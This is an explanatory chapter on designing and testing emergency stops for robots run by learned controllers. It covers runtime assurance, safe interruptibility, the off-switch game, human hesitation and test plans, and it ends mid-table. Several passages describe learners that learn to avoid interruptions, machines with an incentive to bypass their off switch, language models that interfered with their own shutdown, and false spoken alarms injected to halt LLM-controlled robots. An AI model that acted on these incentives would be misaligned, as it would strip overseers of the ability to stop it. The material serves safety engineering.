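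Confirmation takes longer when the frame rate drops. IGATE checks every second frame for a hand, so at 22.3 frames a second, three matching results span 0.18 s. At the 8.4 frames a second it received in the university building, they span 0.48 s, and at its lowest rate of four frames a second, they span 1 s. A designer has to calculate the stopping distance for the lowest frame rate at which the machine is allowed to move, and make the machine stop if the rate drops below that.

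Other timers can add to the delay. IGATE keeps each mode, such as following the operator's face, for at least 1.2 s so that the drone does not keep switching between modes. A stop command has to be exempt from such a minimum.

If a machine can brake gently, the designer can avoid most of the delay by making it slow down at the first matching frame and stop fully once the gesture is confirmed. Waiting for confirmation then adds almost no stopping distance. After a false detection that lasts only a few frames, the machine slows briefly and drives on, which is much less of a nuisance than a stop that somebody has to reset.

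## Keeping the override independent of the learned controller

A stop command still has to reach the motors after the machine has received and confirmed it. If the command passes through a learned controller, how well it works depends on how well that controller was trained. The designer therefore has to decide where the command takes effect.

### Four places where a stop can enter

Robot software usually has layers. A planner chooses the next task, such as fetching a box. A learned controller turns camera images and joint readings into movements, and a motion controller converts these into motor currents. A stop can enter at any of these layers, or it can bypass them all and cut the power.

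| Where the stop enters | What must still work | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the learned controller | Onboard computer, learned controller, motion controller, motors | A situation unlike the training |
| Planner | Onboard computer, planner, a controller that halts when it has no task | A frozen planner, a movement already under way |
| Motion controller | Motion controller, its sensors, motor power | A crash or a wrong sensor reading |
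| Motor power | Contactors, brakes | Welded contacts, worn brakes |

An input to the learned controller can give a smooth halt for a routine pause, but it does not suit an emergency.

A stop at the planner can come too late because many learned controllers produce a batch of movements at once. If a batch holds 50 movements and the robot carries out 50 a second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s can travel 1.5 m after the planner has cancelled the task. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, describes a remedy in which each batch has an expiry time, after which the robot may not use it unless an independent check approves it again. With an expiry time of 0.2 s, the robot would travel at most 0.3 m before it had to brake. Planners that use a language model are also slow, which is one reason IGATE keeps its planner away from the controls.

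A stop at the motion controller replaces the learned controller's commands with a braking command. This is the best place for a controlled stop if the motion controller is conventional software. In many walking robots, however, the learned controller sets the joint targets that keep the robot upright, so the designer needs a separate fallback controller to take over balancing.

Cutting motor power needs no software, but the machine must be safe without power. Gao and colleagues note that IEC 60204-1 usually requires a category 0 or 1 emergency stop, but allows the motors to keep their power if removing it would create further hazards and the machine monitors its own standstill. This exception could help a humanoid, although ISO 13850 does not include it.

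A designer can combine the last two places. The stop command goes to the motion controller and also starts a timer in separate hardware, which cuts the power when it runs out. A robot that brakes from 1.5 m/s at 1 m/s² needs 1.5 s to stop, so a 2 s timer leaves a margin of 0.5 s. If the motion controller does not respond to the command, the robot travels 3 m before the power is cut, and its brakes then have to stop it.

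A learned controller and its safeguard can fail together even when they are separate programs, because they may share processor time, memory, power and position estimates, according to Gao and colleagues. If both use the same wrong estimate of where a person is standing, the safeguard will allow a movement towards that person. A second copy of the same software would have the same faults. In nuclear plants, the established defence is to use differently designed software, according to *GURU* (2026), a design for automating safety-critical engineering.

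### A monitor, a switch and a fallback controller

Engineers can let a learned controller run a machine without proving that the controller is safe if they add a monitor that checks the machine's behaviour, a simpler controller that they can verify, and a switch between the two controllers. This is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to work by Sha in 2001. The general method is called runtime assurance because the protection acts while the machine is running.

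Aviation has a standard for it, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), with the number F3269-21. It applies mainly to unmanned aircraft and covers any "complex function" that did not go through the usual aviation development process, including learned controllers. It requires four parts around that function, each developed to the level of assurance that the hazard demands:

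1. The input manager discards invalid data and checks the rest for consistency. A compass reading of 400 degrees, for example, does not get through.
2. The safety monitor compares the machine's behaviour with a trigger threshold.
3. The switch passes on the commands of exactly one controller at a time, and only the monitor may tell it which.
4. The recovery function, which is the fallback controller, keeps the machine within its safe limits and returns it to normal operation if possible.

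The trigger threshold lies inside the safe limits, so the fallback controller starts before the robot reaches them. If the robot still crosses the limits, the whole arrangement has failed. The protection covers only situations where a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can resolve it. A drone whose fallback is to land on open ground has no protection over a city, even if its monitor works everywhere, and ASTM does not allow its use there.

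To meet the requirement that only the monitor may control the switch, a designer must either feed the person's stop command into the monitor or have it act on the motor power, after the switch. The monitor must also treat a human stop differently from its own alarms. After an alarm, ASTM allows the monitor to return control to the learned controller once the danger has passed, but after an emergency stop only a person may restart the machine.

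Runtime assurance can also overrule a person. ASTM's example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and returns it afterwards. The pilot is the unassured function here. On a remotely supervised robot, the designer can let the monitor overrule a person's order to move but must not let it overrule an order to stop.

The monitor has to be more trustworthy than the controller it checks. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that this can be difficult because many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning. A monitor that compares speed with distance avoids the problem, since an engineer can write its rule in one line.

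### Switching while the fallback can still recover

The monitor must switch before the danger becomes unavoidable. For a wheeled robot approaching the edge of its permitted area, the fallback can still stop in time if

d > v × t + v² / 2a

where d is the distance to the edge, v the speed, t the delay before braking begins and a the braking deceleration. ASTM requires the designer to count every part of the delay, from the sensor reading to the completed recovery. At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.15 s and braking at 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.23 m for the delay and 1.13 m for braking, so the monitor has to switch at 1.35 m.

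This calculation assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay, but a faulty learned controller may be accelerating the robot. If the robot accelerates at 1 m/s² until the fallback takes over, it reaches 1.65 m/s and needs 1.60 m in total to stop. The threshold has to allow for the worst command the learned controller could give.

The same rule protects the stop button, which relies on the fallback controller. If the monitor keeps the machine out of states from which the fallback cannot recover, the stop will work whenever the command arrives, as long as the calculation matches the real machine. PRISM uses simulation to estimate for a humanoid what the formula gives for a wheeled robot.

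A cautious threshold limits the learned controller, which can work only where the fallback could take over. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this for path-following mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They calculate the region from which a fallback controller can safely return the robot to its path, and let the system choose between several fallbacks to suit the circumstances. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples was driving.

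A robot that hovers around the threshold may switch between the learned controller and the fallback many times a second. ASTM recommends preventing this and setting an acceptable rate of false alarms. The usual solution is a second, stricter threshold for returning to the learned controller. The monitor in the example could switch to the fallback at 1.60 m and switch back only at 2 m.

### What the tests have shown

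The most demanding recent flight test had a human pilot in place of a learned controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in September 2024 with the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomy. The protective software blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller whenever the aircraft approached a limit. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. With so few test points, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. The tests show that the method works on a fast, heavy aircraft, but a learned controller could fail in ways that a test pilot would not think to try.

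The evidence for learned controllers on the same type of aircraft comes from preparation for flight. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a simulation in which similar software protected a VISTA flown by a neural network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight in which a neural network would fly in formation with another aircraft. The plan included a safety pilot who could take control at any time, so safety did not depend on runtime assurance alone.

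*RAYA* (2026) tested recovery on a small drone, the Crazyflie, with all computation on board. The drone had to fly six figures of eight in the wind from two fans, either with altered aerodynamics or with a loss of motor power that its controller had no information about. It completed all five flights in each condition with this method, and none with the three other controllers. In one of the ten completed flights, it touched the floor, recovered and carried on. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The rule that decided when and how to recover was itself learned, so the method makes the main controller more robust but does not provide an independent fallback.

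Overriding a learned controller's commands doesn't always make a machine safer. A safety filter is software that changes each command only as much as safety requires. A simple one might limit a robot's speed in metres per second to half its distance from an obstacle in metres, so the robot may approach at 1.5 m/s from 3 m away but only at 0.5 m/s from 1 m. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of protecting drones that had learned to keep apart, when their satellite positioning was poor. Filtering the commands brought no measurable improvement, but correcting the learned controller's position inputs under a worst-case assumption reduced near collisions by 90%.

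According to the paper, the controller had learned manoeuvres that took several steps, and the filter disrupted them because it looked only one step ahead. This is a good reason to give a learned controller better information, but not to route a human stop through it. Corrected inputs help only if the controller responds to them sensibly, and a person usually presses stop because it has failed to do so.

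### How training can teach a machine to avoid a stop

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward, a number the designer assigns to each result. If a stop interrupts a rewarding task, the program may learn to avoid whatever leads to stops. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. An outdoor job therefore brings 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay indoors, so the person has changed its task while trying to keep it dry.

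A radio stop could have a similar effect on a robot that keeps learning while it operates. If the stop is a one-off signal, nobody can interrupt the robot where reception is poor, so it may collect more reward there. A heartbeat removes this advantage because the robot stops when it leaves radio range. A robot could also learn to provoke stops, for instance if staff always return it to a convenient starting point.

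Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the learner's actions with others, such as "stand still". Whether interruptions leave the learner biased depends on how it updates its estimates.

Two classic algorithms differ in just one term. Both keep a value Q for each action in each state, which estimates the total future reward. After each step, they move Q towards a target:

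- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the highest Q among the next possible actions).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the Q of the next action actually taken).

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If a person forces the next action, that action enters Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Its target uses an action the learner would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

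Their counterexample shows how the avoidance arises. In the first of two states, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the machine where it is. Action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, where a earns another 1 but an interruption forces the machine to choose b, which earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, always choosing a is worth 2 without interruptions, and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, a is worth at most 1.75. A learner that includes interruptions in its value estimates therefore settles on b and stays in the first state, where it can't be interrupted.

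The proof for Q-learning has conditions that a real robot can hardly meet. The number of states must be finite, every state must be reachable from every other, and the learner must try every action infinitely often, which is impossible for a robot that can break. The interruptions must also sometimes fail during learning so that the learner can explore. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the share of steps in which the learner ignores a pressed button can be as high as 1/ln t after t steps. After a million steps this is still 7%, which is too high for an emergency stop.

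Many walking robots use controllers trained with a third family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, which adjust the controller directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe to interrupt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, including one in which the learner can step on a button that disables its interruption. The paper classes policy gradient, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes helps. When several learners train together, interrupting one can change what the whole group learns, a further problem that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines.

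A power cut does not fit this theory well. The learner still chooses an action, but the robot cannot carry it out, so even Q-learning would record that the action achieved nothing. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting these records is also likely to introduce a bias. The safest course is to finish training first and keep the controller's parameters fixed while the robot works. A fixed controller cannot learn from stops, although the next version can if its training data include them.

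### The off-switch game

A machine might also have a reason to accept a stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that aims to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. Given a possible action, the machine has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

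Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +1 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −1. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it waits for a person who never errs, the person allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6. The machine therefore does better by not disabling its off switch.

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e. This is more than 0.2 only while e is below 0.4. Above that error rate, the machine would do better to bypass the person.

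The more confident a machine is that its action is good, the less human error it can tolerate. If it believes with probability p, greater than one half, that the action is good, and the person errs at rate e, then acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − e. Waiting is therefore better only while e is below 1 − p, which is 10% at 90% confidence and 1% at 99%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a machine never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, but that a machine certain of the goal gains nothing by deferring to a person who errs. They give the example of a driverless car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler on board.

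*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in its model, a machine dealing with a person of limited rationality leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone may not be sufficient.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person's choice always reaches the machine correctly. Their analysis can be extended to an unreliable channel, though their paper does not do this, because a misread command has the same effect on the machine as a human error. If a gesture system misreads 9.5% of commands, as IGATE did in flight, a machine that is more than 90.5% confident that its action is right does better by ignoring gestures, even if the person never errs.

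False stops can make waiting worse than acting at once, because they prevent good actions, but missed stops alone cannot. In the first example, if the channel only misses stops, at a rate m, waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.4m, which never falls below the 0.2 for acting at once. Lost messages have a similar effect to false stops if the machine treats silence as a stop. When the link fails in a share q of cases, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − q), which beats acting until q reaches two thirds. If the machine is 99% confident that the action is good, the limit for q is only about 1%. Such a machine would have the strongest reason to bypass a fail-safe channel that stops it too often.

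Few robots today calculate the value of their own off switch, so the game describes an incentive and does not predict what a given robot will do. In tests, however, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown. Whatever its incentive, a controller can disable a stop only if it has access to the stop. The learned controller should therefore have no way to change the watchdog's time limit, reset the stop or write to the switch, and the contactors should not take commands from the computer that runs the controller.

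### When the learner asks a person to take over

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) presents a method by which a learned controller can also request help before anything goes wrong. The robot first learns by imitating a person's demonstrations. During operation, the program gives control to either the robot or the person at every time step, and after each attempt it trains the robot on the person's corrections. The robot therefore learns from an intervention as an example of what to do, not as a penalty to avoid.

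According to Gao and colleagues, two measurements trigger a request. One is novelty, which the program measures by how much several versions of the controller differ on the next movement. The other is risk, a learned estimate of the probability that the task will fail. Control returns to the robot when its intended movement agrees with the person's and the risk has fallen below a second threshold.

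In a study, ten participants each played a card memory game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs. Both the robots and the participants performed better with ThriftyDAgger than with the next-best methods, and it interrupted the participants less.

The program sets its thresholds by how much of the person's time is available. If the budget covers a tenth of the time steps, it requests help in roughly the most unusual or risky tenth, however dangerous the rest may be. It also defines risk as the risk of failing at the task, so a robot about to insert its peg perfectly while a colleague's hand is in the way would have no reason to request help. Gao and colleagues therefore regard these requests as an addition to physical safeguards.

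A takeover also needs a working link and a person who is free to respond. If the handover takes five seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 7.5 m. The robot should therefore reach a safe waiting state before it requests a takeover, and stay there if no one responds. The person must be able to stop it at any time, even without a request, because a learned controller that fails to detect its own mistake will not request help.

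## Who may stop the machine, and whether people will

A stop helps only if the person who sees the danger can use it and decides to. An open stop works for anyone who can reach it, including a prankster. A restricted stop requires a key, a code, a registered handset or a recognised face, so the person in danger may be unable to use it. IGATE's face check, for example, often rejected its own operator.

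*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines who may halt escalators, chemical plants, trains and AI systems. It illustrates the problem with restricted access through a scenario in which the software controlling a connected oven lets it overheat, and the only person in the room is a child without an account.

### Anyone may stop, few may restart

For most machines, an unnecessary stop wastes time, but a missed stop can kill someone. One British train operator counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, according to Perez. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Those delays are a nuisance, but they are worth accepting if the same alarms can save a passenger.

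Anyone should be allowed to stop such machines, but only authorised people should be allowed to restart them. A person only has to notice that something is wrong to stop a robot, but must know that the cause is gone and that nobody is still within its reach before restarting it. Aviation regulators apply the same distinction. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second crash and before any finding of cause, and the US regulator let each aircraft fly again only after its operator had completed specified repairs.

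Open access should be limited to the stop function, because a stranger who can take over or redirect a robot could drive it into someone. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only copied the owner's display name. It may be acceptable for a machine to shut down on a stranger's order, but not to give the stranger control.

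Open access also makes it hard to find out who pressed the button. London's railway byelaws set a fine for setting off an emergency system "without reasonable cause", but a fine deters only people who expect to be caught. A robot can record which of its buttons triggered a stop and save the last few seconds of video, which may discourage pranks without requiring people to identify themselves before they press the button.

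### When stopping is itself dangerous

The rule needs limits where an abrupt stop can hurt people. In July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Its engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

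Refineries and railways give ordinary staff and passengers only limited power to stop operations. Under California's refinery rules, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. On modern trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes while the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out.

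A robot can likewise offer everyone a mild reaction and reserve the drastic one for trained people. The table shows one possible division.

| Machine | Anyone nearby may trigger | Only trained people may trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Full stop | Restart |
| Humanoid on its feet | Balanced halt | Power cut while it is standing |
| Drone in flight | Hovering, or landing at a site chosen in advance | Stopping the motors in the air |
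| Driverless car | Immediate stop at low speed, otherwise pulling over | Immediate stop in fast traffic |

A driverless car needs a way to be stopped immediately at low speed, because pulling over can also do harm. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 6 m while pulling over in San Francisco. A bystander who sees someone under a car needs the car to stop where it is.

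Firefighters and police officers may need more access than the public, since they may have to move a machine that blocks their way. During the San Francisco power cut, they had to telephone Waymo to get vehicles moved. A key or code for emergency services would be faster, but each service would have to keep it secret and know which machines accept it.

### False spoken alarms

Voice is the most open channel, because anyone within earshot can speak a command and a loudspeaker can play one. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested what happens when a language model decides whether to obey a spoken alarm. Like jamming, a false alarm can halt a robot without giving the attacker control of it.

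The robot existed only in simulation. At each decision, the model received a generated picture of a home, a household task such as fetching a bottle, the conversation so far and a transcript of the microphone audio. It then chose one of 25 actions, including stopping. Steinberg and Gal inserted short false alarms into the transcript. They compared four models under seven standing instructions, which ranged from trusting the audio to distrusting all of it.

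The table gives the share of false alarms that stopped the robot under four of these instructions. It covers only the five most effective of the 15 alarms.

| Instruction to the model | Average of four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio | 67.6% | 45% and 84% |
| Obey only registered voices | 57.8% | 39% and 94% |
| Check the alarm against the picture | 30.6% | 10% and 71% |
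| Treat all audio as unreliable | 11.7% | 2% and 30% |

The instruction about registered voices achieved little because the models receive only text and cannot tell who is speaking. Distrusting all audio worked much better against false alarms, but the models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings, so a person shouting a warning would rarely affect the robot.

Distrust of an alarm did not keep every robot working either. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL stopped or took another unproductive action in 98% of false-alarm cases, usually by acknowledging the alarm and not continuing its task. This figure overstates the effect of the alarms, since the model also chose unproductive actions in about two thirds of decisions without any alarm.

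The results look just as bad for someone who needs the robot to stop. A false alarm and a genuine one can have the same wording, so a model that stops for 67.6% of them misses almost a third of real calls for help. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows no more than one failure in ten demands. A language model is therefore unsuitable for this decision, whether its instructions favor stopping or continuing.

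A spoken stop should go through a separate program and bypass the language model, as it does in VoiceGuard. Someone could still trigger it with a loudspeaker, but Steinberg and Gal point out that a person with that kind of access could also unplug the robot or block its path. The program should run on the robot itself, because an attacker who got into an online speech service shared by a whole fleet could halt every robot at once.

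### Buttons that nobody presses

People may not use a stop control even when everyone has access to it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

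Two of the riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, so at least some people were willing to help. They may not have noticed the button, or thought that only staff were allowed to use it. Indifference is less likely, because a study of security-camera footage from several countries found that someone intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

The transit authority responded by telling people that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency" with the red button at either end, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach.

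In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second rider, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person directly ahead pressed the button and that the rider suffered a hand injury. The publicity may have helped, but the accidents also differed in that the second rider had someone close by, who was probably near the button at the bottom.

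Hiding a stop button is a poor way to prevent pranks. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Engineers can reduce the harm from a prank by making the stop gentler. For ordinary halts, Washington's escalators already had a "glide stop" that stopped them within 60 inches (1.5 m). An emergency stop can't always be that gentle, but designers can often choose a braking rate that protects both a person in the robot's path and the load it carries.

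Household robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya (2026) argue in *Equanimity in HRI* that they need a simple and reliable way to be switched off. They note that the humanoid robot Pepper has its emergency button on its back, just below the neck, and Tiago has one on its base. A visitor facing Pepper would not see the button or want to reach around the robot to find it. A label on the front could show where the button is and that anyone may press it.

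### How long supervisors wait

Trained people hesitate too, even when the rules require them to act. Pilots must break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites. These pilots know the procedure and have the controls in their hands. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so pilots probably learn that continuing is fine.

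In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) measured when people step in to help a robot. Twenty-seven participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. Everyone saw the same recorded runs, in which the robot got stuck or missed an unexplored tunnel. They could intervene once per run by setting a point for the robot to drive to.

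The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. If the other two groups waited equally long, the paper's analysis of variance implies that novices intervened roughly 70 seconds earlier. The reported p-value of 0.006 for the effect of expertise overstates the evidence, because the test treats each participant's four interventions as independent.

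Waiting was often the right choice here, since a stuck robot in a tunnel endangered nobody. The robot explored more ground after interventions by intermediate and experienced participants than it did alone, but it did no better after interventions by novices. Waiting would be dangerous around people. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem itself, but a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 15 to 30 m in that time.

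This experiment is only indirect evidence that too much trust delays a stop, because Jiang and colleagues did not measure trust and their participants gave directions rather than pressing a stop button. Participants' confidence in their interventions did not rise with experience. On a ten-point scale, novices rated it at 7.0, experienced participants at 6.8, and those in between at 4.2.

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports that operators of real search robots described a similar change in their own attitudes. They managed the robots closely at first but came to trust them, especially after watching them complete courses alone. They also had good reason to avoid taking manual control, because robots had rolled over and been damaged when operators did so.

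That is a reason to avoid hasty takeovers, but not to avoid stopping. On level ground a wheeled robot is safe at rest, so a supervisor who is unsure can stop it first and look for the problem afterwards. An employer can encourage this by making restarts quick and never blaming supervisors for an unnecessary stop. If every stop means a ten-minute delay and an explanation to the manager, supervisors will wait until they are certain something is wrong.

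### False alarms and misplaced trust

People also learn to wait when false alarms are frequent. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) states that high false-alarm rates reduce operators' trust in robots. It cites earlier work for this but doesn't give the size of the effect. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya describe a similar problem in hospitals, where nurses and doctors hear so many alarms that they may ignore critical ones.

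An accident at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, shows how a familiar alarm can mislead people. In November 2014 the control system warned of high pressure in the building. The operators attributed the pressure to a common, long-standing problem with condensed water in the pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

Even a fairly good monitor can give far more false warnings than real ones. If it gives one false warning an hour and a real danger arises once in 200 hours, the supervisor deals with 200 false warnings for each real one. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* describes a proposal for software that learns which warnings an operator dismisses and then suppresses them. After 200 dismissals it might well suppress the real one too, so such software should never control a warning about danger to people.

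Removing the cause of needless interventions is safer. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) presents a method that estimates which situations will look dangerous to a supervisor and keeps the robot out of them, even when they are safe. In a user study, this significantly reduced unnecessary interventions compared with a standard method. It should also help in real emergencies, because a supervisor who regularly sees a robot drive fast towards a wall and brake at the last moment learns to ignore the sight, and will react late if the brakes fail.

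Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to how well a robot works. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who worked with a responsive robot gave it an average trust score of 67, against 39 for a less responsive version. Accuracy on the shared task was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. The main analysis covered 24 sessions and left out five in which communication had broken down badly.

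A robot's performance also affects how much people trust it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot completed a delivery and fell to 57.0 after it failed one. In the delivery task, an apology with suitable expressions then restored the lost trust. But an apology doesn't fix the robot, so a supervisor reassured by one may react more slowly to the next failure.

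People's reported trust is also a poor guide to what they will do. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes a flying experiment in which the reliability of the data changed the results but had no measurable effect on the trust pilots reported. In another set of experiments, 34 professional pilots tended to use automation more than 30 students did, although both groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed. To learn whether supervisors will stop a robot in time, designers should therefore measure their reaction times rather than rely on a questionnaire.

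### Reluctance to switch a robot off

Some people hesitate because switching off a robot feels unkind. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws beside a robot arm that moved as if it were interested in their work. After about two minutes, a researcher asked each student to turn the arm off to prevent overheating. For half the students, all motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed. For the others, it folded slowly inwards before the power went off.

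Of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse, 17 described it in negative terms, many of them related to death. Only three of the 20 who saw it fold up used negative terms, while the other 17 said, for example, that it had gone to sleep. The arm looked nothing like a person, so the reaction may be stronger with a humanoid.

The students had no emergency to deal with, and the researchers recorded their reactions after the arm had switched off, so the experiment does not show that anyone stopped the arm too late. But someone who found the collapse upsetting might hesitate next time. Oberlender and Erel cite earlier studies in which people were slower to switch off a robot that seemed intelligent and agreeable, or left it on when it objected.

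A gentle shutdown might not remove this hesitation. Students who saw the folding movement rated the arm as more likeable and more intelligent, the same qualities that made people hesitate in the earlier study. It is unknown whether these effects cancel out. In routine use, a folding movement is harmless and may reduce wear on the robot's joints. In an emergency, the arm should stop as fast as its load allows, and no robot should plead with a person who is trying to stop it.

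### What justifies trust in an override

People have good reason to trust an override if they have seen it work, know where it works and can tell that the machine has received their command. A demonstration should use the actual machine and stop, with the radio off if the stop is meant to work without it. Watching a robot complete its tasks shows that it usually works as intended, but not whether the stop works.

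Users also need to know the range. Most people can't judge it by eye, so staff could paint a line on the floor where coverage ends. A handset button that lights up only while connected is better, because walls, people and interference change the range.

If a request to stop isn't acknowledged, people may assume that it has failed and do something dangerous. In 2013 an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen, including children, climbed out at the ends of the carriages onto the track. In 2023 about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers let themselves out of a train at Clapham Common station in a similar way. Perez observes that the alarms worked both times, but that nobody told the passengers.

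A person who tries to stop a robot faces the same uncertainty for a shorter time. A humanoid takes a second or so to come to rest, and during that time the person can't easily tell whether it is stopping or has missed the command. A lamp or a tone on the robot could confirm the command within a tenth of a second. The signal has to come from the robot because a handset that has lost its link cannot receive a reply.

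The acknowledgement should come from the part that carries out the stop. In Steinberg and Gal's test, Qwen3-VL, when instructed to distrust audio, acknowledged 88% of the false alarms without halting. A person who heard such a reply would believe the robot was about to stop. A lamp wired to the contactors or the brake command avoids this mistake.

"Command received" also has to look different from "safe to approach". A robot that has received the command may still be moving, and someone who reaches in too early could lose a hand. The lamp for "safe to approach" should light up only when sensors confirm standstill and the motors can't restart. If its bulb fails, people will wait unnecessarily, whereas a lamp that goes out when the machine is safe would falsely indicate safety if its bulb failed.

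If the machine doesn't acknowledge a stop command within about a second, people should move out of its path and try a different channel, such as a cord or a wall button, because repeating a command over a dead link wastes time. This instruction belongs on the handset, next to the stop button.

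## Testing the override before and during use

Demonstrating a stop a few times reveals only its most common failures. To find the rarer ones, a tester has to break each link on purpose, many times and under real working conditions.

One example is a 200 kg warehouse robot that carries loads of up to 100 kg at 1.5 m/s. It has a radio stop with a 300 ms watchdog, an emergency stop button on each side, and a camera program that stops the robot when someone holds up one arm. A learned controller steers it, while separate hardware applies the brakes and cuts the motor power.

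### A test plan for one robot

The tester first sets the longest stopping distance that counts as a pass. After a link loss, the fully loaded robot travels up to 0.45 m before the watchdog expires and another 1.13 m while braking at 1 m/s², so a limit of 1.8 m leaves a small margin. The tests need a full load because the same braking force slows an empty robot at 1.5 m/s² and stops it within 0.75 m of braking.

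ASTM's *Standard Practice for Implementing Communications Impairments on A-UGV Systems* (2021) describes four ways to disturb the link to a driverless industrial vehicle: interrupting it, discarding some messages, limiting the data rate and delaying messages. Software on a wired part of the network can do all of this repeatably, which is hard with real radio interference. Because a robot may react unexpectedly, ASTM recommends first testing it while it is active but standing still. The tester then runs the task with an intact link, to confirm that the robot can do it, and finally with the disturbed link.

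During an interruption, the network may lose messages, or it may store them and deliver them all when the link returns. Old "run" messages must not restart a stopped robot. ASTM lets whoever orders a test accept a robot that resumes by itself, but a radio stop should pass the test only if the robot waits for a person to restart it.

ASTM's practice does not cover connections inside the robot, so the table adds faults there.

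| Stop | What the tester does | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
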